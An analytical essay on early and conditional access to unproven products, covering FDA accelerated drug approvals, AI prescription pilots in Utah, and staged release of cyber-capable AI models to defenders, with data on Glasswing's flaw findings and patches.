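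Doug Ingram, then Sarepta's chief executive, also defended the delay. In the company's third-quarter 2025 results, he called ESSENCE "a particularly challenging trial to execute" because the diseases are extremely rare and progress over decades. This is a fair explanation for slow recruitment. Sarepta also had less reason to hurry than most companies running difficult trials, since its four Duchenne products brought in $370 million that quarter.

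In June 2026, the FDA accepted Sarepta's application to convert both approvals, and it plans to decide by February 28, 2027. By then, golodirsen will have been on sale for more than seven years. BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure* notes that the drugs could leave the market if the FDA refuses. PPMD's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval for AMONDYS 45* (2026) tells families that the drugs remain available until the decision. Pat Furlong, who founded the patient group PPMD, praised the FDA's "regulatory adaptability" and asked it to evaluate treatments with rigour.

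### Elevidys

Sarepta's fourth treatment, Elevidys, carries much greater risks. It is a gene therapy that uses an engineered virus to deliver instructions for making a shortened form of dystrophin. Patients receive it once, and doctors cannot remove it. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 for young boys who could still walk.

Its confirmatory trial, EMBARK, missed its main goal. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated boys improved by 2.6 points in a year and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Treated boys did better on some secondary measures, such as the time they took to stand up. Parents and patient groups argued that these improvements matter in daily life.

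In June 2024 the FDA accepted that argument and granted full approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. Peter Marks, who headed the centre responsible for gene therapies, again overruled his reviewers. The parents' argument had merit, because being able to stand up from the floor matters more to a child than a fraction of a point on a scale. But a trial that measures many outcomes will often show improvement in a few by chance, and EMBARK was not designed to support conclusions from its secondary measures.

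The patients who could not walk had the greatest need, but the evidence for them was the weakest because the EMBARK trial had included only boys who could. They also faced more danger, because doctors set the dose by body weight, so older and heavier patients receive more of the virus, which can injure the liver. Two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure. *After patient deaths, FDA to trim gene therapy's approval* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that a third patient died after treatment, but that the FDA attributed only two of the deaths to Elevidys. More than 900 people had received it.

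In June 2025 Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk. The FDA briefly halted all shipments in July. In November the FDA (2025) removed patients who cannot walk from the label and added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about liver failure. Treated patients must now stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months. Sarepta must also follow 200 patients for at least a year after treatment to measure the risk to the liver.

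That study should better show how often the liver is injured, but without a placebo group it cannot show how well Elevidys works. Sarepta says longer follow-up already answers this. PPMD's *Sarepta Shares Topline Three-Year EMBARK Data for ELEVIDYS in Ambulatory Duchenne Patients* (2026) reports statistically significant benefits in movement after three years. But the boys on placebo had received Elevidys after the first year, so Sarepta had to compare the treated boys with similar patients outside the trial. The result is encouraging but weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

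Sarepta is still testing Elevidys in patients who cannot walk, with an additional drug to suppress the immune system. In August 2026, it expected to finish enrolling that group by the end of the year. A small, closely monitored study like this should have come before general sale.

Fidler (2026) reports in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that sales of Elevidys are falling and that Sarepta has lost most of its market value over two years. Investors and doctors reacted to the deaths and the failed trials, but they had not reacted to nine years of missing evidence for eteplirsen.

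### How common are doubtful approvals?

Aduhelm and the Sarepta drugs are well known because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to how the FDA usually behaves. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a January 2025 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined a wider sample of 24 accelerated approvals and identified problems with three: Aduhelm, Exondys 51 and Makena, the premature-birth drug that took twelve years to leave the market.

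The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisory committees or both. For two of them, it had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. For one drug, records of some meetings with the company appeared to be missing.

The other 21 approvals raised no such concerns, which supports the industry's claim that the pathway usually works as intended. But a sample of 24 is too small to give a precise rate. If the inspector general had drawn the drugs at random, the true share of doubtful approvals could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 32 percent.

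The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must advise on an application. The FDA declined, and the recommendation was closed without action in May 2026. The FDA accepted a second recommendation, to keep better records of its meetings with companies. Better records will help investigators after a bad decision, but requiring the council's advice might have prevented one. In all three cases, staff or advisers had objected before the FDA approved the drug.

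### Full price for unproven benefit

A company can charge as much for a drug with accelerated approval as for a proven one. Biogen launched Aduhelm at $56,000 a year, Sarepta priced eteplirsen at about $300,000 a year for a typical patient, and one infusion of Elevidys costs $3.2 million.

The House investigators found that Biogen had priced Aduhelm to make it one of the most successful drug launches in history, and had forecast peak sales of $18 billion a year. The Alzheimer's Association, which had campaigned for the drug, called the price "simply unacceptable". Biogen halved the price within months. By then Medicare had raised its monthly premium for 2022 by $21.60, about half of it to cover the drug's possible cost, so millions of people who would never take Aduhelm paid higher premiums because of it.

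Cancer drugs show the same pattern on a larger scale. Naci and colleagues attribute $2.9 billion of Medicare's extra spending to uses that companies later withdrew, and $11.9 billion to uses with no survival benefit, including some that the FDA had converted to full approval. They note that a drug's price has no consistent relationship to how much it helps. Prices also don't rise when a trial proves that a drug prolongs life, so insurers don't reward a company for running such a trial.

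Naci and colleagues suggest that Medicare pay less for a drug until the company proves its benefit. This could work in the earlier example, where a drug with sales of $200 million a year had a 40 percent chance of failing its trial, making each year of delay worth $80 million. Suppose Medicare and other insurers paid only 60 percent of the price until the trial succeeded. The company would take in $120 million in a year of delay. Finishing the trial would give it a 60 percent chance of $200 million, also worth $120 million on average, so it would no longer profit from waiting.

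Companies reply that early revenue pays for the confirmatory trial. This objection is serious for a small company with one product because, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out, accelerated approval now helps such companies survive as well as getting drugs to patients sooner. Insurers could meet much of the objection by promising to pay the withheld 40 percent if the trial succeeds, which would give lenders a reason to advance the money. That promise would help least with drugs whose trials are likely to fail, which are the drugs patients and taxpayers most need protection from.

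Patients complain instead that insurers often respond to a high price by refusing to cover the drug or by adding conditions. Patterson and colleagues argue that limiting access for people with serious conditions "defeats the basic tenets of insurance". A lower initial price would give insurers less reason to limit coverage.

### Clinics that sell unproven treatments

Some businesses have used the language of early access to sell treatments that no regulator has assessed. Most of them sell injections of what they call stem cells, often taken from the patient's own fat or bone marrow. Leigh Turner, a bioethicist at the University of California, Irvine, counted 2,754 clinics selling such treatments in the United States in 2021, up from 570 in a 2016 count.

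The federal Right to Try Act gives these clinics little help, because it covers only drugs in active development and bars companies from charging more than their direct costs. Many clinics argued instead that a patient's own cells are not a drug, so the FDA cannot regulate them. Federal appeals courts rejected versions of that argument in 2021 and 2024.

In 2017 Ajay Kuriyan and colleagues described three women with macular degeneration, an eye disease of old age, who had each paid a Florida clinic $5,000. The clinic injected cells from their fat into both eyes on the same day. Their sight had ranged from nearly normal to poor, and within a year all three were legally blind or worse. At least one had found the clinic listed on the US government's register of clinical trials and thought the treatment was research. A real trial would have treated one eye first and would not have charged for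 it.

Several states have since written laws for this market. In 2017, Texas allowed doctors to offer experimental stem cell treatments, but only to patients with a terminal illness or severe chronic disease, and only if supervised by an ethics board. A much looser Florida law, which took effect in July 2025, lets doctors sell unapproved stem cell treatments for orthopaedic problems, wounds and pain if they tell patients the FDA has not approved them and get the cells from an FDA-registered facility. Like Montana's system of experimental treatment centres, the Florida law does not require patients to be seriously ill or to have run out of other options.

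Clinics and their supporters say that patients should be free to use their own cells, and that many report less pain. Some patients surely do feel better, but knee pain comes and goes, and an expensive injection can have a strong placebo effect. In 2023 Ken Mautner and colleagues published a randomised trial that compared three kinds of cell injection with a cheap, widely available steroid injection in 475 patients with knee arthritis. After a year, none of the cell treatments had reduced pain more than the steroid.

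## AI tools for patients and disabled people with few alternatives

Some AI tools raise much the same question about early access as an unproven drug does, because the user gets most of the benefit and bears most of the risk. If software wrongly renews a patient's blood pressure tablets, the patient suffers, and harm to others is usually small. Developers and regulators have tried early access for such tools several times since 2023, though they have not always chosen the users with the most to gain.

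### Blind users and GPT-4

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could also interpret images. Paying customers could use it for text from the first day, but OpenAI gave image input to only one partner, Be My Eyes. Blind and partially sighted people use the Be My Eyes app to video call sighted volunteers for help.

Software that describes the inside of a fridge may help a blind person a good deal, though it is of little use to a sighted person. It may help even when volunteers are available, because it answers at any hour and a blind person can use it to read a bank statement without showing it to a stranger.

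Be My Eyes started with nearly 200 testers. By September it had 16,000, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day. In its safety report on image input that month, OpenAI wrote that testers had found basic errors stated with great confidence, such as naming a dish that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes made these errors less common during the test but still warned people not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross a street.

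Those tasks are among the most valuable the tool could do for a blind person. The warning was still sensible, because a blind user cannot check the tool's description of a label against the label itself. Be My Eyes had a good remedy, since users who doubted an answer could still call a volunteer.

Testers also wanted descriptions of people's faces. OpenAI restricted these in the summer of 2023, partly because the model could identify some people from their photographs, which meant bystanders bore some of the risk. Jonathan Mosen, a blind user in New Zealand, told the *New York Times* that he was disappointed because he felt he should have the same information as a sighted person.

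OpenAI began offering image input to ChatGPT subscribers in late September, about six months after the first blind testers got access. The company gained thousands of testers with a strong reason to report mistakes, although it could not learn from their requests how the wider public might misuse the feature.

### A cloned voice for people losing speech

In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. Only a small group of partners could use it, and a general release did not follow. The partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial.

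Doctors at one partner, a neuroscience institute in Rhode Island, used Voice Engine to recreate the voice of Alexis Bogan, who was 21 and had lost her fluent speech after surgeons removed a brain tumour. They took the voice sample from a video she had made at school. Bogan could then type a sentence into her phone and have it spoken in her old voice.

The short sample mattered because Apple's competing tool, released in 2023, originally required about 15 minutes of reading aloud, which someone who has already lost their speech cannot do. But OpenAI also partnered with HeyGen, which makes videos with artificial presenters for businesses, so it did not choose all its partners by this kind of need.

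A year later OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine to the public. Carlos Pereira, who runs Livox, a maker of communication software for disabled people, praised the voices but told TechCrunch that he could not build them into his product because they needed an internet connection and many of his customers had none. Early access therefore did not help those customers.

OpenAI had good reason to be careful, since in January 2024 someone had used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. But ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning since 2023, so fraudsters did not need OpenAI's version. OpenAI's restraint probably prevented little fraud, while people who had lost their speech had to look for other suppliers. ElevenLabs later gave free licences to some people with motor neurone disease.

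### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Utah has let an AI do work that American law normally reserves for licensed professionals. Through a program called a regulatory sandbox, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive some rules for a company that wants to test a new product. In January 2026 the office allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

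Patients must already have a prescription from a licensed professional, and they pay $4 per renewal. The AI may not renew controlled drugs or change the treatment. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Doctors check fewer decisions as Doctronic's pilot goes on, and a second pilot, run by Nolla Health, has a similar plan. In the table, Doctronic's stages come from Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the final sampling rate from Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and Nolla's plan from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

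| Physician review | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 requests in each group of drugs | First 100 patients, with two physicians for each |
| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 in each group | Up to 500 patients |
| Afterwards, a sample | About 10% | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

Doctronic's first five months went fairly well. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and that the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Agreement was 97 percent when approval by either the first or a second physician counted, and the company has publicised this figure. The 91 percent is the better measure, because the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had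 not approved, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

Both physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered. Some of the drugs, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require regular blood tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found nothing in the public documents to show that the AI has access to test results or doctors' notes. If it doesn't, it may renew a drug despite an abnormal result, and a physician who also hasn't seen the result will agree. Agreement with physicians is in effect a surrogate endpoint, and a doubtful one for these drugs. A clinical endpoint would measure whether patients miss fewer doses and stay healthier.

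Utah planned to measure such benefits, but postponed most outcome measures until it knew more about safety. About three months into the pilot, the state wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit. Some users had praised the service for being available at all hours and in several languages.

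The pilot has also been small. Between January and September patients made 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If the AI completed all 13, they made up more than 2 percent of its completed requests. Physicians can stop such mistakes while they approve every request, but not once the AI works alone.

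The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and recommended in a letter of April 20 that the pilot be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a licensed physician still reviewed every decision. That was a fair reason at the time, but it will not justify the pilot's later stages.

The State of Utah did make changes. Its slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*, list the removal of one drug, outside checks on Doctronic's data and clearer liability terms. In them, the state also asks the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

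### A first prescription for acne

Nolla's one-year pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, lets an AI start a treatment rather than continue one. It covers mild to moderate acne in adults, and the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Human clinicians handle any other drug, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

A patient pays $4.99 a month, proves their identity, gives consent and answers questions about their health. The app then photographs their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if it judges one suitable, a prescription. The patient reports back every week, and if their case isn't improving, the AI passes it to a clinician.

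The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot start before late December. To move on, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

These conditions would expose a badly flawed system, but they could easily miss a rare danger. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61 percent chance of seeing none among the first 500. If the AI then made five dangerous mistakes in its next 5,000 prescriptions, a 10 percent sample would have only a 41 percent chance of including any of them. Patients might report some of the mistakes, though.

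That is probably good enough for acne creams, but it is much less reassuring for Doctronic, which plans to check about the same share of renewals, including those for a heart failure drug.

Utah's second pilot better protects patients' ability to seek compensation. Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and required patients to take disputes to individual arbitration, according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article. By contrast, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. A patient who accepts the risk of a new product should not also have to give up compensation if it injures them.

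Neither pilot selects patients by expected benefit. State officials justify the pilots partly by long waits and a shortage of health workers, which are forms of unmet need. But any adult in Utah with suitable acne can join Nolla's pilot, even with easy access to a dermatologist, and Doctronic's users have all seen a prescriber before. Nolla says it started with acne because it is well understood and low risk. Utah is therefore using the lowest-risk rule, with benefit as the eventual aim.

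### Whom should clinical AI treat first?

In November 2025 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American organisation that studies digital health products, held a workshop in Washington on AI that treats patients with little or no human supervision. Health system leaders, insurers, developers and officials attended. PHTI's 2026 report on the workshop argues for comparing such AI with the care patients actually get. Only about half of American patients receive the care that guidelines recommend, and only one in four adults with high blood pressure has it under control.

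Whether a medical AI helps patients depends on the care they would otherwise get, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that treating high blood pressure prevents three strokes or heart attacks per 100 patients. An AI's mistakes cause one serious injury per 100, and a doctor's mistakes cause half as many. Patients who leave a good doctor for the AI suffer 0.5 more serious injuries per 100. Patients who would otherwise get no treatment suffer 3 − 1 = 2 fewer strokes, heart attacks or serious injuries per 100.

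PHTI accepts that companies may test new tools in lower-risk patients, but wants them to move quickly to high-risk patients, who have the most to gain. It acknowledges that using the tools with high-risk patients may require stronger evidence. The participants disagreed about which group should come first.

The case for starting with low-risk patients is that any new system has faults, and it is better to find them where they do little damage. Use by acne patients will also reveal a faulty identity check or a failed alert to a doctor. The deaths after treatment with Elevidys show the danger of giving a product to the neediest patients too soon.

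Besides causing delay, starting with low-risk patients can leave a company knowing almost nothing about how its AI performs for high-risk patients, even after a long, successful pilot. Good results in a healthy 40-year-old with slightly raised blood pressure are weak evidence that the AI will work well for a 75-year-old with kidney disease who takes ten drugs. The company would do better to keep the first stage short and then run a controlled trial in high-risk patients, with doctors closely supervising the AI.

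Some of the disagreement comes from conflating clinical risk with lack of care. An uninsured person with uncomplicated high blood pressure and no doctor is fairly safe to treat and has a lot to gain. Some workshop participants came close to this distinction when they suggested giving priority to the people whose current care the AI could improve most. Utah could set a similar priority by recruiting first in counties with few doctors.

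Mental health is a harder case, because the people who most need help are often those at greatest risk. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults. Its users' symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, considerably more than those of people on a waiting list, which is a realistic comparison for many patients. The trial excluded people who were actively suicidal or psychotic, and staff monitored the conversations. It therefore supports offering such a chatbot to people with milder illness who can't find a therapist, but gives little support for using one alone with the most severely ill.

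Comparing AI with existing care can also excuse bad care. The workshop report notes that poorer health systems may accept weaker evidence when their patients' alternatives are worse. Accepting weaker evidence can be right for a patient today, but if a cheap AI makes officials less willing to hire doctors, the next AI will only have to beat even worse care. Regulators could guard against this by raising the standard an AI must meet when they renew its permission.

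### TEMPO and payment for results

In December 2025, the FDA announced a national pilot that more closely resembles early access for drugs, called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The FDA agrees not to enforce certain requirements for the time being, such as marketing authorisation, so that selected companies can offer digital health devices before meeting them. In return, the companies collect and report data on how the devices perform in ordinary use, which they can later use to apply for authorisation.

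The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare programme for people with common chronic conditions. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas:

- early risk factors for heart, kidney and metabolic disease, such as high blood pressure
- established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, such as diabetes
- chronic muscle and joint pain
- depression and anxiety

The FDA began taking statements of interest in January 2026, and Medicare scheduled ACCESS to start in July.

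ACCESS pays care providers in full only if their patients improve, for instance by lowering their blood pressure. Providers who use a device that does nothing should therefore earn less. Accelerated approval doesn't link price to benefit in this way.

It could still earn them something, because blood pressure varies from day to day and people often join a programme after an unusually high reading. If a patient's usual reading is 140 and they join on a day when it is 150, their next reading will probably be about ten points lower even if the device has no effect. Medicare can correct for this by comparing participants with similar patients who joined later, or better still by choosing at random who joins first.

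### Conditional approval for medical language models

TEMPO and the Utah pilots are effectively conditional approvals, since permission depends on evidence still to come. Germany has had a formal version since 2020. Its public insurers must pay for an approved health app for a year while the maker gathers proof of benefit, and the government can extend this by another year. If the maker fails to provide the proof, the government removes the app from the list of covered apps.

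Language models are harder to approve this way. In *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) call for adaptive policies and regulatory sandboxes, but also explain why these models are hard to monitor after release. Doctors and patients can use a general model for purposes nobody tested, and the model can give different answers to the same question. Regulators also depend on clinicians to report harm voluntarily, and a clinician may not notice that an error in a patient's notes came from an AI.

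Developers also keep changing their models, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. The PHTI workshop discussed approving a principle, such as safe adjustment of medication, instead of one version of the software. Once a company had proved its method of adjusting doses safe, later products could use it without a full new review, which would avoid a lot of repeated testing. But Ong and colleagues warn that American regulators already clear many devices because they resemble earlier ones, and that small differences can build up until a new device is very unlike the one regulators examined thoroughly. A language model could change in the same way within months. A reasonable compromise would let companies make minor updates freely, provided each version passed a fixed set of difficult cases that the company had not seen.

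Utah's slides instead compare overseeing an AI to training a doctor. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing authority would continue to supervise it. The advantage is that an AI would gain independence one task at a time, as a junior doctor does. The comparison is weaker for mistakes, because a faulty update can affect every patient that day rather than the one patient affected by a junior doctor's mistake.

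Software has a large advantage over drugs because it can record every decision it makes. The evidence required after approval therefore need not depend on exhausted hospital staff filling in forms, as it did with convalescent plasma. Researchers would still need a comparison group and a measure of patients' health. Utah will have to decide whether to extend Doctronic's twelve-month agreement when it expires in January 2027.

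## Frontier models released first to cyber defenders and biologists

Unlike an AI that renews prescriptions, a model that can break into computers puts people who have never used it at risk, but the same skill can also protect them. Developers of such models have therefore looked for first users who can fix software that many people depend on.

### A head start for defenders

Differential access means shaping who can use an AI capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, say they coined the term in a May 2025 report. That report argued that developers usually decided whether to release a hacking capability by asking how criminals might misuse it, and rarely asked which defenders could use it safely. Withholding the capability from everyone is also risky, because attackers may steal a model, build their own, or wait for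 a free one that is nearly as good.

The report recommends tighter control over access as models' capabilities become more dangerous. A developer should promote a weak capability widely and help defenders adopt it. With a stronger one, it should check each user and limit what they can do. With the most dangerous, it should refuse access by default and admit only a few defenders, or run the model for them and give them the results. To choose defenders, the developer should consider how much damage an attack on them would do to others, and how well they can use and protect the model. An attack on a water company, for example, may do great damage to others, but the company may have very little ability to use or protect the model.

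Defenders need a head start because repairs take time. Suppose a popular program has 100 serious flaws that only a new model can find, and its maintainers can fix ten a month. If attackers and maintainers get the model on the same day, open flaws fall steadily from 100 to zero over ten months. The average is 50, so total exposure is 500 flaw-months. If the maintainers get the model eight months earlier, only 20 flaws remain when attackers get it, and exposure falls to 20 flaw-months. This makes everyone who runs the program safer, including people who have never heard of the model.

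Freely downloadable models have trailed the best ones by roughly eight months, according to Ee and Kraprayoon. The value of those months depends on how fast maintainers fix flaws. If they can fix only two a month, the same head start cuts exposure from 2,500 flaw-months to about 1,760, a fall of 29 percent instead of 96. The example also assumes that users install every fix immediately. But a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, which leaves users who are slow to install it worse off for a while.

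Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that a head start delays a model's other benefits, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes a developer's claims about its model harder to check.

### Project Glasswing and what followed

The 2025 report described a possible "rapid response force" of organisations central to the software supply chain, such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three were among the 11 partners when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was withholding from the public.

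Anthropic chose the partners and promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. They could scan code for flaws and test their own systems by attacking them. In return, partners would share what they learned with each other as far as they were able. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days and published its first results after 45. These duties were looser than those a drug company accepts with accelerated approval, since no partner had to show by a set date that access had done any good.

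The 150 or so organisations that Anthropic added in June were based in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5, the successor model, inside security products. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer who receives only a suggested patch cannot ask for an attack, whereas someone with direct access can try to steer the model towards harm. Daniel Stenberg's first scan of curl worked in a similar way. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software.

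Anthropic's models for the general public block most security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on October 6 that vetted users could apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. Glasswing's members are moving to the highest level. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
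|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations that do security work | Organisations that test systems by attacking them | Organisations with authority to test critical systems, such as power grids |
| What it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Attacks on critical infrastructure as a test, research into the most severe techniques |
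| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Who decides | Anthropic, aiming for two days | Anthropic, aiming for two weeks | Anthropic together with the US government |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and a description of their work. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access must show a track record, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Applicants for the two higher levels must also attest to background checks and controlled devices. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

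These rules rank users mainly by trust, whereas Glasswing selected them mainly by how many people an attack could hurt. The change helps small defenders. The volunteer in the first section, who maintains unaudited code for hospital equipment, could now get Defense Access within days if they pay for a Claude plan and secure their account.

Most users must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic could use the same arrangement to learn about benefits by asking each approved team how many flaws it had found and fixed. France already requires drug companies to record patient outcomes in return for early access, and a count of repaired flaws would be much easier to collect.

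OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and widened it to thousands of defenders in April. Users who verify their identity get fewer refusals, and some can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version adapted for defensive work. Ee and Kraprayoon contrast Anthropic's small first group with OpenAI's preference for wider distribution and graduated safeguards, which OpenAI calls "controlled acceleration". OpenAI's approach reaches small defenders sooner, but each additional user is another possible source of leaks.

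Google has used an allowlist called Fairwind, and it also limited the first release of its Gemini 4 Argon model. An allowlist, where the developer approves customers by name, is quick to set up, but organisations not on it have a harder time finding out what they need to do to join.

### Washington takes a part in choosing

In June 2026 the US government began to influence who got access to frontier models first. Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards that blocked security work, and Mythos 5 was for approved defenders. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic suspend all access to both. Access resumed on July 1.

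OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, and officials helped choose early customers for Sol and Mythos 5. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

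The government has good reasons to be involved. Its intelligence agencies may know which power companies foreign hackers have already broken into, and Anthropic probably doesn't. Officials can also compare needs across the whole country, while each developer mostly sees the needs of its own customers.

But the FDA publishes the conditions for early access to a drug, and a company that disputes a withdrawal can appeal in writing. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A hospital or foreign bank that is left out therefore cannot tell whether the reason was its need, its trustworthiness or its nationality. The June suspension was also a blunt way to manage risk, because it cut off everyone, including defenders, from Mythos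 5 for 19 days.

### How many flaws have maintainers fixed?

Glasswing has produced something like post-market evidence, mostly about open-source software. By May 22, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects, reported 23,019 possible flaws, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, then checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real and that 1,094 (62.4 percent) were high or critical.

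Far fewer led to repairs. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws by then, and they had patched 75. It gave three reasons:

- Most of the reports were recent, and the industry normally allows 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw.
- Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches.
- Maintainers already had too much to do, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

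Readers can use later figures to judge these reasons. The table covers flaws of every severity, and its November column comes from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

| Anthropic's count | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those early reports still had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these reports were probably duplicates, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. Still, the 90-day window can no longer explain much of the shortfall, which is most likely due to the overload on maintainers.

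Anthropic is short of people too. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws but reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report many of the rest.

### Two ways to count the fixes

Critics give much lower figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found in September that maintainers had fixed only 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8 percent. He took the 202 from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. In November he counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

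The percentage is misleading because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and Anthropic had reported fewer than one in seven of its findings by November. The count of fixes is probably too low as well. Between Garrity's two counts, the number of fixes in the ledger rose from 202 to 217, while the number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629.

Part of the gap may come from how the ledger works. Anthropic first publishes only a coded fingerprint of each finding, then reveals the project and the flaw once the time for private repair has passed. This protects users, but outsiders cannot yet check most of the 629. Garrity searched public security records and found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marked fixed. He is right that Anthropic should explain why its figures disagree.

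Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump in duplicates from two in September to 1,670 in November therefore shows that the list contained a lot of repetition. VulnCheck also cites the jump as a sign that other people were finding flaws Anthropic had yet to report, but it is weak evidence of delay. Garrity's better evidence is that maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

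### Real flaws and serious flaws

By November the outside firms had confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed. That figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the code. It shows that the model seldom reports bugs that don't exist, but not that the bugs it finds are worth a volunteer's time. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

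Claude also exaggerates severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Maintainers may have some reason to play down flaws in their own work, but they know best how people use it. The security firms, which have no such reason, had also agreed with only 62.4 percent of Claude's serious ratings in May. Under its policy on reporting flaws, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when ratings differ. Before the maintainer has assessed the flaw, however, an inflated rating can lead them to look at the wrong report first.

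The problem may grow as Anthropic sends out findings without human review. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October 8 the company had sent nearly 5,000 unverified findings to maintainers who had asked for everything. By November 2 it had cut that count to 3,225 by removing duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn, so roughly a third of what those maintainers received was probably not worth reading.

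Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which curl joined in the autumn, likewise leaves maintainers to check the results. Stenberg received 45 reports. Of the first 34, curl rejected 19, more than half, as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had nine left to assess. A larger share of the reports would probably be real for a neglected program, but such a program is less likely to have anyone with time to read 45 of them.

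### Fewer attacks?

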